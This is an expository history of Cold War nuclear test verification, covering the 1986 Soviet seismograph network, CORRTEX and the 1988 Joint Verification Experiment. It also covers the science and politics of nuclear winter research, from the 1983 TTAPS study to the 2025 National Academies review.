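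### The American seismographs of 1986

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after a 19-month halt. In May 1986, during the halt, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismographs around the test site in Kazakhstan. Installation began in July. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a paper for a 1988 scientific colloquium, Moscow had never before let American scientists into the country to verify arms control.

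The network began with three temporary stations, which worked well. One recording, made 255 kilometres from the source, clearly shows a chemical explosion of only about 10 tons. The Soviet side had set off such charges, with yields known in advance, so that the scientists could see how the local rock carries seismic waves. Such recordings helped them judge how small an explosion a network inside the country could detect. They could not settle whether past nuclear tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, because a 10-ton charge is far smaller than a bomb of that size.

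The stations showed that Moscow would now accept foreign instruments on its soil, which it had refused in 1962. The partners moved the stations after a further agreement in 1987, and by late 1988 they had four, at Obninsk, Kislovodsk, Arti and Garm. An American university consortium, IRIS, was arranging a much larger permanent network with the Academy.

The United States had passed up earlier chances to do the same thing. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a station at Obninsk. The Soviet side accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States decided that new export controls prevented it from supplying the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House rejected the idea. That same year Barker complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields.

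### Why Washington wanted CORRTEX

From 1983, the Reagan administration pressed for a different way of measuring yields, which used the shock wave in the rock right beside the bomb. The American version is called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). The administration wanted to use it on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons and expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

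Officials described CORRTEX as a direct measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb objected that there is no such difference. Both a CORRTEX cable and a seismograph record an explosion's effect on the surrounding rock, and an analyst must then estimate the yield using a model of how that rock behaves. A cable ten metres from the bomb still has an advantage over a seismograph thousands of kilometres away, because the analyst needs to know about much less rock. But the administration's figure of 1.3 depended on the analyst having good information about the test site, and the Office of Technology Assessment argued that seismology would be about as accurate with the same information. In its view, the two governments could use CORRTEX on a few tests to calibrate each site and then go back to seismographs.

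Moscow had argued for seismology, and Soviet seismologists told American colleagues that they could estimate yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2. The choice of method was also relevant to what the two sides wanted next. Seismographs can detect a secret test, so they would be useful under the complete ban that Gorbachev was proposing. CORRTEX works only if the testing country announces where and when it will test and lets the other side drill a hole.

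The Soviet government went along with the American proposal anyway. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that, after the testing halt failed to win over Washington, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the Americans, because they hoped for larger agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet weapons scientists, who welcomed the idea, saw it as a way to continue their own tests.

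### How CORRTEX works

Drillers make a second hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, about ten metres away, and lower an electrical cable to a point below the depth of the explosion. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, short-circuiting it at the point the wave has reached. As the wave advances, the intact part of the cable gets shorter and the pulses return sooner. Within a few thousandths of a second, the equipment has recorded the shock wave's speed, which is higher for a bigger bomb.

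To convert this into a yield, American analysts fitted a formula to their own past tests. In the version that the Office of Technology Assessment gives, the radius *R* of the shock wave in metres, *t* milliseconds after the explosion, is

*R* = 6.29 × *Y*<sup>1/3</sup> × (*t* / *Y*<sup>1/3</sup>)<sup>0.475</sup>

After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 100-kiloton explosion has travelled 14.1 metres, and the one from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled 15.1 metres. A one-metre error in the cable's position changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons, so surveyors have to map the hole with lasers or gyroscopes.

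The formula holds only for a short interval, from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds for a 150-kiloton explosion, when the type of rock makes relatively little difference. It also fits some kinds of rock badly, and for one small explosion in loose sediment it gave only about 60 per cent of the true yield. Van der Vink and Paine describe a 62-kiloton American test in granite for which the average estimate was 110 kilotons when analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 kilotons when they used 3.7. The analysts knew which stretch of data to trust because they had tested in similar rock before, but they had no such experience at Semipalatinsk.

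### Measuring a bomb without revealing its design

Few governments would let a rival work as close to a nuclear weapon as CORRTEX requires. The foreign team has to spend about ten weeks at the test site watching the preparations. It must also examine the outside of the canister that holds the bomb and the diagnostic equipment, because a long canister can distort the shock wave. When the bomb explodes, the cable picks up its electromagnetic pulse. CORRTEX needs the pulse's arrival to start its clock, but a detailed recording of the pulse would reveal the weapon's design and performance.

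American engineers designed the CORRTEX equipment not to record the sensitive details, and the United States could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada work the same way. Limits on canister size and on the material that could fill the hole would make the readings easier to interpret, but would also restrict what each side could test. The American weapons laboratories studied these restrictions and concluded that they could accept them for several years, although experiments with nuclear directed-energy weapons would be harder to protect because they needed larger canisters and more instruments.

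### The explosions of August and September 1988

On 17 September 1987 the two governments agreed to resume talks on testing, first to improve verification of the 1974 treaty and then to negotiate further limits, with a complete end to testing as the ultimate aim. At the Washington summit that December they agreed to design a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would measure one explosion at the other's test site. The American Secretary of State, George Shultz, and the Soviet Foreign Minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. By then senior scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories had been helping the diplomats in Geneva, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

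In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union "the information it needs to accept the routine U.S. use of CORRTEX". It also said that the United States had to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

The first shot, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the United States had not violated the treaty, because Soviet seismographs, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department declared the explosion "in conformity" with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said it was clearly below the limit.

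Both measurements can be sound. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX overestimated it by 11 to 16 per cent, well within its stated accuracy. But the State Department was now attributing an estimate above 150 kilotons to measurement error, the same explanation American seismologists had given for the Soviet tests that the administration called likely violations.

The second shot followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves, and another seismic analysis, based on the first swing of the P waves, gave 112. With an uncertainty factor of 1.5, an estimate of 113 would put the yield between 75 and 170 kilotons. A factor of 1.3 narrows the range to 87–147 kilotons, entirely below the limit.

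The US government would not publish its own measurements of the Soviet test. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC stated under oath that Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told him in July 1989 that the Soviets had suggested releasing them and the Americans had refused. Officially, the US government maintained that the two sides had never agreed to release them.

When an NRDC lawsuit sought the data, a former American ambassador to the talks said so in a declaration to the court. The case ended after the Soviet Union broke up, without the release of the data.

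Scientists outside government had to look for other ways to check the seismic method. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had recorded suitable waves from four of them, and the seismic measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30 per cent. This check was limited because it covered only four tests and relied on the Soviet Union's own figures. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) reported that a new magnitude formula for Semipalatinsk fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

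### The 1990 protocols

In February 1990 the Bush administration sent Congress its first report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. The administration no longer accused Moscow of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. That June, George Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols to the treaties of 1974 and 1976. For weapons tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side gained the right to measure the shock wave on site or to use seismic stations on the other's territory.

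The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they entered into force in December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never used CORRTEX on a Soviet explosion under either treaty, although the United States had insisted on the right to do so for seven years.

### Fact-finding, political cover or personal contact

In the bargaining model, Soviet yields were private information, and Moscow could not settle the dispute by announcing them. A measurement that both sides observe can avoid this problem. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Soviet offer was itself informative. A better calibration of Semipalatinsk would apply to past tests as well as future ones, so a government that had been cheating would have been foolish to invite it.

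Some evidence suggests that the experiment settled the factual dispute. The Bush administration softened the accusation within a year and a half. That change fits what officials could have learned from a calibration shot, which shows how large a magnitude a known yield produces at Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had also handed over the yields of five past tests, which would have helped in the same way. However, no public document shows an official revising an estimate because of these data, and the case for Soviet compliance was already strong before the first shot. Livermore had made it in 1987 and the Office of Technology Assessment in May 1988. A new administration and much better relations with Moscow could also explain the milder wording.

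The White House declared on the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, without waiting for a careful analysis, that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX" (Reagan Library, 1988). The timing supports the view that the experiment gave both governments a public justification for something they had already decided to do. They had agreed in 1987 to work towards ratification, and the James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power.

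Political cover can still be necessary. Senators had refused to approve the treaty because they doubted the measurements, and ratification requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The experiment also settled practical questions, such as whether a foreign team could work beside a nuclear weapon for weeks without learning its secrets. The political decision came first, and the experiment probably made it easier to carry out.

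Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said he was certain that the main result was the chance for "interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", rather than any monitoring procedure. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying that, now that he knew Soviet people, he couldn't imagine how the two countries could start a war. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Russians and Americans date the cooperation between their weapons laboratories from the experiment and the talks that followed it.

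These recollections come from proud participants and appear on a website that celebrates the cooperation, so they are weak evidence that contact changed government policy. They are much better evidence of what happened among the scientists, who had never worked together before. American scientists had similarly come away from Geneva in 1958 with a better opinion of their Soviet colleagues' intentions, but the talks still failed. In 1988, besides the goodwill among scientists, both governments wanted an agreement.

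### Whether CORRTEX delayed a wider test ban

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a diversion. In their account, American officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the weaknesses of seismology, then spent years negotiating over a method that is useless for monitoring a complete ban. Neither man was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the NRDC and had advised Senator Edward Kennedy on nuclear testing.

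The critics' best evidence comes from the other side of the debate. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear policy, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues", because the more time negotiators spent on techniques irrelevant to a complete ban, the easier it would be to hold off demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same. Some of the pressure came from Congress, where from the autumn of 1986 the House of Representatives voted four times to join a halt on tests above one kiloton, though the Senate defeated a similar proposal.

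It is harder to show that a wider ban would have come sooner without CORRTEX. The Reagan administration openly said the country needed to test, and it had turned down Gorbachev's moratorium when verification was hardly the main issue. If officials had accepted the seismologists' figures in 1983, they would still have opposed a ban, but they would have needed another argument against it. Van der Vink and Paine themselves conclude that the primary obstacle was that successive administrations were unwilling to consider giving up new weapon designs. Supporters of a ban probably lost some momentum because of the insistence on CORRTEX, which also used up the negotiating time that the 1987 agreement had reserved for a first step.

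The second step did not follow as planned. When Bush submitted the two treaties to the Senate, he said that the United States would need a period of experience with the new protocols before it could consider further limits, but he did not specify how long. But in September 1992 Congress halted American tests until the following July, allowed at most 15 more after that, and banned them after the end of 1996 unless another country was still testing.

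## The nuclear winter studies and what they found

In the 1980s, while Washington and Moscow argued over the size of Soviet tests, scientists studied how smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would affect the climate, a question neither government could answer from its secret files. Some calculated that the smoke would block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents even in summer, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Teams could measure an explosion at Semipalatinsk, but this prediction was not open to experimental test, "at least not more than once", as Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983).

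### From city fires to failed harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) traces the steps the prediction depends on, from the choice of targets to the change in temperature. The heat of a nuclear explosion lights fires over a wide area, and the blast starts more. To estimate the smoke, scientists multiply together the area burned, the fuel per square metre and the share of that fuel that turns into smoke. The smoke's colour also matters, because black soot from flaming fires absorbs sunlight, while the paler smoke from smouldering fires mostly scatters it.

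The cooling also depends on how high the smoke rises. Smoke that stays below about 2 kilometres cools the ground very little, and rain soon washes it out. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1985 review of research at the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes simulations in which intense city fires lifted most of their smoke to between 5 and 10 kilometres, while smoke from forest fires mostly stayed below 3. In a firestorm, winds blow in from all sides and feed a single column of hot air, which can carry some soot into the stratosphere. No rain falls there, so the soot can remain for years.

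Soot cools the ground because it absorbs visible light about ten times as well as it absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the ground gives off heat. Little sunlight gets through the smoke, but heat still escapes upward, much as it does on a clear night. Land cools within days, but the oceans store so much heat that their surface cools by only a few degrees, which keeps coasts milder than continental interiors.

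Crops can fail from cooling much too small to freeze the ground. According to Sagan, cooling of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and maize, and a drop of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. People far from the war would also go hungry, partly because some countries relied on imported food. Japan, for example, bought about three-quarters of its food abroad.

### How TTAPS calculated a nuclear winter

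Before 1982, scientists who studied the long-term effects of nuclear war had concentrated on fallout, damage to the ozone layer and dust. A 1975 study by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the dust would have little effect on the climate. Then the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences asked two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, to study how a nuclear war would affect the atmosphere. They realised that earlier studies had overlooked smoke, and estimated that a million square kilometres of forest might burn and release about 200 million tonnes of it. They warned that this smoke could affect the climate, but did not calculate a temperature change or estimate the smoke from burning buildings.

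Five American scientists were already re-examining the 1975 findings on dust, partly because of what spacecraft had shown about dust storms on Mars. When they heard about Crutzen and Birks's work, they added smoke to their calculations. Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science* in December 1983, and the study became known by their initials, TTAPS.

The TTAPS study linked three sets of calculations. The first estimated how much smoke and dust an imagined war would produce. The second followed how the particles clumped together and fell out of the air. The third calculated the temperature at each height in a single column of air from the sunlight and heat passing through it and the mixing of warm and cool air. This column model was one-dimensional, with height but no latitude or longitude, so it could not show winds carrying smoke away or mild sea air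 warming the land. It also used average sunlight for the whole year instead of following the seasons.

Their baseline was a war of 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the yield aimed at cities and industry. The table reconstructs the amount of smoke from the assumptions Sagan gives for cities and the Livermore review gives for forests.

| What burns in the baseline war | Area (km²) | Fuel burned per m² | Share that becomes smoke | Smoke (million tonnes) |
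|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities | 12,000 | 100 kg | 1.1% | 13 |
| Suburbs | 230,000 | 15 kg | 3.6% | 124 |
| Forests | 500,000 | – | about 3% | 80 |

These add up to 217 million tonnes, close to the 225 million usually quoted for the baseline. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, that is less than a gram per square metre. In the TTAPS calculation, it was enough to cut sunlight at the ground by more than 95 per cent for over a week in the middle northern latitudes. Land temperatures fell by about 35°C and stayed below freezing for around three months. Smoke caused most of the cooling in the first months, and stratospheric dust prolonged it.

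### The 100-megaton city case

TTAPS also modelled several dozen other wars. In the smallest, a thousand 100-kiloton warheads set fire to the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The total yield was a fiftieth of the baseline, yet sunlight again fell to a few per cent of normal.

From this, Sagan inferred "a very rough threshold" of a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 million tonnes of smoke, above which the effects would quickly become severe. If he was right, even a fairly small attack could ruin the attacker's own climate.

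The small war had such large effects partly because TTAPS used different assumptions about smoke for it. In the baseline, 1.1 per cent of the fuel burned in inner cities became smoke. The city case assumed 3.3 per cent, with all of the smoke rising high into the atmosphere. Even at that higher rate, producing 100 million tonnes of smoke would require burning about 30,000 square kilometres as densely packed with fuel as a city centre, two and a half times the inner-city area in the baseline.

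Real cities differ greatly in how much they would burn. Livermore scientists simulated a one-megaton explosion over an imaginary city of identical two-storey wooden houses and over San Jose, California, as it was in 1968. Outside the zone of heaviest blast damage, more than ten times as much fuel burned in the imaginary city as in San Jose, mainly because the San Jose explosion was over thinly built land with many vacant plots. Where warheads were aimed could therefore matter more than how many were used.

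The Livermore scientists expected mainly regional cooling from less than about 50 million tonnes of smoke, and cold and darkness over much of both hemispheres from more than about 300 million. Between those amounts, the result depended heavily on the season, the height of the smoke and how black it was. This supports Sagan's view that the danger grows quickly over some range of smoke, but it doesn't support naming a particular number of warheads that would set off a nuclear winter.

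### How independent was the Soviet confirmation?

Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations" of the climatic catastrophe. The main one came from Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He had a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. TTAPS lacked this kind of calculation, which Sagan had said would be helpful.

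Much of what is known about the model's origins comes from the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment by American intelligence agencies. The Soviet Union sent Aleksandrov to the United States in 1978 to study climate models, under a 1972 scientific exchange agreement. On later visits he used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, and he took home two versions of an American model. He and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov ran a simplified version on a Soviet BESM-6 computer, which took many hours to do a calculation that a Cray-1 could do in about eight minutes.

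The Soviet team worked very fast. American analysts thought it probably got its basic data in April 1983, when the TTAPS team presented its draft to other scientists in Massachusetts. By August, Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had a printed report in English for a conference at Erice in Sicily. Their report was the first three-dimensional test of the TTAPS findings. In 1984 they improved the model further by letting the winds move the smoke, which earlier models had kept in place.

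Aleksandrov's results were a partly independent check on how the atmosphere would respond to a given amount of smoke. His team used a more realistic type of model than TTAPS and also found severe cooling. But the model's code was derived from an American one, and the smoke estimate came from American work, so any overestimate of the smoke in TTAPS would have carried over into the Soviet results.

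The American models from groups at NCAR, Livermore and Los Alamos had the same weakness, because they also kept most of the original assumptions about smoke. The agreement among all these models was therefore "somewhat deceptive", according to the Livermore review. Four teams had tested how the smoke would affect the climate, but none had yet tested the assumptions about the smoke itself.

The CIA assessment was harsher about the Soviet work, calling it unconvincing and badly documented. The analysts believed Moscow wanted it mainly for propaganda. They also reported that Soviet scientists privately admitted to errors that made their results too severe, while publicly saying the effects were certain. Intelligence analysts writing about a rival in 1984 were hardly neutral, and they said they were not judging whether nuclear winter was real. Their account of the model's origins is more useful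 than their opinion of the people who ran it, because the account is specific and fits what the Livermore scientists wrote about the shared assumptions.

### Milder cooling from better models

Livermore scientists began exploratory studies in early 1983, after reading Crutzen and Birks and a draft of TTAPS, and the laboratory started a formal programme late that year. By 1985 the three-dimensional models showed considerably less average cooling over land than the TTAPS maximum, though temperatures in the middle of continents still fell by about as much as that maximum. Final temperatures were also higher than in TTAPS, because TTAPS had started from a yearly average much colder than a midcontinental summer.

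The estimate for forest smoke shrank more, and cities became the main concern. Many American missile silos are in fields and prairie, not woodland. One detailed study of the targets estimated at most 2.2 million tonnes of smoke from forests and other wild land, compared with 80 million in the TTAPS baseline, although other scientists thought the new figure was too low.

In early 1983, the Defense Department had asked the National Academy of Sciences for a study. The Academy released the National Research Council's report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), in December 1984. The committee considered a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but would not endorse any particular temperature estimate, partly because the amount of smoke was so uncertain. Its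 survey of fire experiments suggested that 1 to 6 per cent of the material burned in cities might become smoke, and the weather added further uncertainty.

Some reviewers of the draft thought the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee published numbers anyway, partly because people might have taken a report without conclusions as a refutation of nuclear winter. That was sensible, provided readers paid attention to the ranges. J. B. Knox of Livermore, who sent the summary to colleagues in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (1984), was relieved that the report was as good as it was, but thought it played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires. Birks, Turco and Toon were all members of the committee, so it was not a panel of outsiders.

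In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modellers at NCAR, published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, which had carried Sagan's article. Using a three-dimensional model, they found much milder cooling than TTAPS had, more like autumn than winter. They thought a global apocalypse extremely unlikely but still considered the threat to food supplies serious.

The largest international study came from SCOPE, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, part of the International Council of Scientific Unions. Its scientists published one volume on the atmosphere and another on ecology and farming in the mid-1980s. They aimed for a "middle ground" between the mildest and the worst cases. SCOPE drew on a wider range of countries and disciplines than any earlier study, but Crutzen and Ackerman helped write the first volume, so it too was partly a review by the theory's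 founders. The United Nations published its own study in 1988.

In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and the other three TTAPS scientists reviewed all this work. They reported that SCOPE's later update, the UN study and a review by the World Meteorological Organization broadly agreed. Smoke could cut sunlight by half or more across a hemisphere. Land under the smoke could cool by an average of 10 to 20°C, and the interiors of continents by 20 to 40°C. Researchers had also found new dangers, including failure of the monsoon rains and severe damage to the ozone layer.

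By then the estimates of smoke had changed in both directions. Some types of fuel, such as building timber, turned out to be only a third to a half as plentiful as the first studies had assumed. But burning cities would produce five or six times as much soot per tonne of fuel as TTAPS had assumed, and rain would initially remove less of it. Turco and colleagues concluded that the corrections largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed relatively little. That is generous to the 1983 paper, because an average cooling of 10 to 20°C is only about a third to a half of the 35°C drop in the TTAPS baseline, though still far more than crops could survive.

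The basic physics held up in all these reviews. If fires put enough black smoke high into the atmosphere during the warm months, the continents will cool. The evidence for human extinction was always much weaker. Twenty scientists, mostly biologists, had written in a companion paper to TTAPS that extinction "cannot be excluded", which acknowledged how little they knew without estimating a probability. Soviet scientists went well beyond this, claiming that a nuclear war of any size might end the human race. Even TTAPS predicted milder cold on coasts and in the Southern Hemisphere, and a recovery within months to a few years. The reviews of the later 1980s warned of a threat to most of the world's population, mainly through hunger, but this does not imply that nobody would survive.

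### Smaller wars and the dispute over fire

Research nearly stopped when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when Brian Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that a war between India and Pakistan, with far fewer weapons than TTAPS had considered, could cool the whole planet. Most later studies of such regional wars also found global effects, according to Scouras and colleagues, but scientists at Los Alamos found almost none.

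In the Los Alamos team's simulations of the fires, most of the soot stayed too low to last. Many other researchers had started with a quantity of soot already high in the atmosphere. So the two sides disagree more about how a modern city burns than about the climate. How cities burn was also the weakest part of the work in 1983. Scouras and colleagues point out that some studies take their smoke estimates from earlier papers without describing a war, which makes results hard to compare.

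Congress ordered a new review in a law for the 2021 fiscal year, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee proposed four wars for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but it did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any war would cool the Earth. It found the greatest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would respond. Fires in older cities may be a poor guide to fires in modern ones because building materials have changed, and researchers know little about how rubble burns. The committee also criticised many earlier studies for assuming far larger arsenals than exist today.

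*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. To narrow the disagreement, the National Academies committee wants research groups to run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The groups in Boulder, Moscow, Livermore and Los Alamos did something similar unintentionally when they all used the TTAPS smoke estimates. The committee wants separate comparisons for fuel, fire and rising smoke, because climate models can agree with one another while sharing a mistake about the fires. The United Nations has also returned to the subject, with a scientific panel due to report in 2027.

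## What nuclear winter changed in Washington and Moscow

In December 1987, four years after the TTAPS study, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. In July 1991, George Bush and Gorbachev signed START, which limited each side to about 6,000 long-range warheads, though its counting rules allowed somewhat more in practice. Some scientists and historians think fear of nuclear winter helped bring about these treaties. They can cite a remark Reagan made in 1985 and what Gorbachev said after he lost power.

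### What the leaders said at the time and later

Reagan brought up nuclear winter himself in an interview on 11 February 1985 and called it "possible," according to the Reagan Library's transcript (1985). He said "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that a nuclear war could end with no victory for anyone, because it would wipe out the Earth as we know it. He said a volcano in the 1800s had changed the weather so much that snow fell in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that.

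The reporters had asked Reagan whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to develop a defence against missiles, would protect the whole population or only missile sites. He replied that it should stop missiles wherever they were heading, and he used nuclear winter to explain why. Earlier in the interview he had said he would continue the research even if Moscow agreed to deep cuts in its weapons. He had announced SDI in March 1983, seven months before Sagan made the theory public, so nuclear winter cannot have been his original reason for it.

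A Retro Report documentary on nuclear winter includes Reagan's remark but omits the part about missile defence. It then cuts to Frank von Hippel, a physicist and former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, and then to the signing of the INF Treaty. Von Hippel says Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that the finding made him more worried about nuclear war and the arms race. Members of the federation had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1983, so von Hippel was well placed to know, but his account is second-hand.

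In August 1994, Gorbachev told the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov that taking charge of the nuclear "button" in 1985 had not felt dramatic. He said he already knew how powerful the weapons were, and "I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" The historian Vladislav Zubok quotes the interview in an essay for Boston Review. Gorbachev also said that a thousandth of the accumulated weapons could destroy all life on Earth. A thousandth of the world's arsenal was about 13 megatons, far less than the 100 megatons that Soviet scientists had said would be enough to end or ruin the human race. He was either speaking loosely or remembering an extreme version of the theory. The interview is fair evidence that he had heard of nuclear winter when he took office, but in the passage Zubok quotes he doesn't say that it changed any decision.

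In the 1986 remarks that Zubok quotes, Gorbachev gave other reasons for disarming. Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik that October, he warned that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. He came closest to the idea of nuclear winter when he told Richard Nixon that a weak country could set off all its nuclear weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide for itself and "a slow killing for the adversary". Sagan had made a similar point about attackers ruining their own climate. But Gorbachev was speaking soon after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and he may have been thinking of radioactive fallout.

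### What American intelligence expected of Moscow

The CIA assessment of December 1984, produced with analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department, was much more sceptical. The analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear policies or programmes as a result of the research alone, partly because the scientific evidence was not yet convincing. More importantly, in their view, Soviet leaders saw no sign of the United States changing its own weapons programmes in response. Each government could therefore treat the other's inaction as a reason not to act.

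Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the main promoter of the nuclear winter research, had reportedly briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the General Staff on the theory. But the analysts had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military, and had found no contact between the civilian climate modellers and the people who designed nuclear weapons or planned their use.

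They did see a well-organised propaganda campaign, aimed first at scientists abroad. Moscow hoped these scientists would persuade the Western public, and eventually Western leaders, that the United States had too many weapons. Between August and October 1984, the Soviet Union discussed nuclear winter in foreign broadcasts and press releases about once a week. At some conferences, the Soviet organisers had drafted the final report before the foreign guests arrived.

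The campaign and the doubts that Soviet scientists admitted in private do not show that Soviet leaders disbelieved the theory. A government can also make propaganda out of a danger it believes in. The analysts admitted they did not know the leaders' private views. Their sources were mostly scientists and diplomats, along with foreign media reports and one recent Soviet defector. The assessment is therefore much better evidence of what Soviet scientists and officials were doing than of what the Politburo believed.

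The analysts also considered what would happen if Soviet leaders came to believe the theory of nuclear winter. Soviet war plans called for massive strikes, if possible before the enemy could fire. According to the theory, such an attack would be suicidal even if most of the bombs fell on American soil. The Soviet Union might suffer somewhat more than the United States, because the prevailing winds would quickly bring it smoke from America and Europe. The analysts predicted that officials whose plans conflicted with the theory would demand "exceptionally high standards of scientific proof", which scientists probably could not provide.

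One suggestion was to watch Soviet food stocks. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival on stored supplies, but surviving a nuclear winter would require about a year's worth. A large increase in stockpiles might therefore be an early sign that senior officials were taking the threat seriously, since a government is unlikely to spend that much money on a theory it is using only for propaganda.

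The analysts thought a joint study was unlikely. Moscow said publicly that the theory had been adequately proved, and it wanted Soviet research to look independent. Some Soviet scientists were interested in joint experiments, but higher officials had apparently vetoed them. Moscow had also shown little support for proposals to run Soviet and American climate models on identical data. The comparison could have shown whether the Soviet results came from the climate model or from its exaggerated smoke assumptions, but it might have forced Soviet scientists to accept publicly that the effects would be much milder.

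The analysts had expected Moscow to keep opposing large cuts in its heaviest missiles, but in preparing for Reykjavik in 1986 Gorbachev authorised a 50 per cent cut in intercontinental missiles, including the heaviest. He had become leader three months after the analysts finished their work. Their narrower claim, that nuclear winter alone would not produce such cuts, is harder to test because so much else changed in Moscow at the same time.

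### How one finding supported opposite policies

The amount of smoke from a nuclear war depends on how many warheads the two sides fire, how many get through and how much each one burns. Disarmament would reduce the first, missile defence the second, and different warheads and targets the third. People who already favoured any of these policies could therefore find support in the TTAPS study.

Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), found that most strategists used nuclear winter to support views they already held. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or a strategy that relied only on the threat of mutual destruction. Rueter and Kalil also describe a smaller, more flexible group in the centre.

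The two camps also disagreed about what causes wars. In the bargaining model, nuclear winter makes more settlements acceptable because it makes war worse for both sides. But the governments negotiating over missiles were comparing a treaty with a continued arms race, and the prospect of a worse war favours a treaty only if the treaty makes war less likely. Officials who believed that large arsenals kept the peace could see nuclear winter as a reason to keep them, and according to NTI (2023), an American nuclear security organisation, some policymakers did. Others feared that a wider understanding of the effects would make the threat to use nuclear weapons less credible.

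Strategists outside government began studying the military consequences in 1984. In *Nuclear winter*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Philip Romero asked what would happen if national leaders took the science seriously, without judging whether it was right. He thought that at first they would stop planning to attack cities with reserve forces and would make each phase of a nuclear campaign much smaller, so a war might last longer. Later they might develop low-yield warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding, which could allow them to fight a nuclear war without causing a nuclear winter. Romero noted that many of these changes followed from trends in weapons technology that were older than the TTAPS study. Even if the Pentagon had adopted them, it would be hard to show that nuclear winter was the reason.

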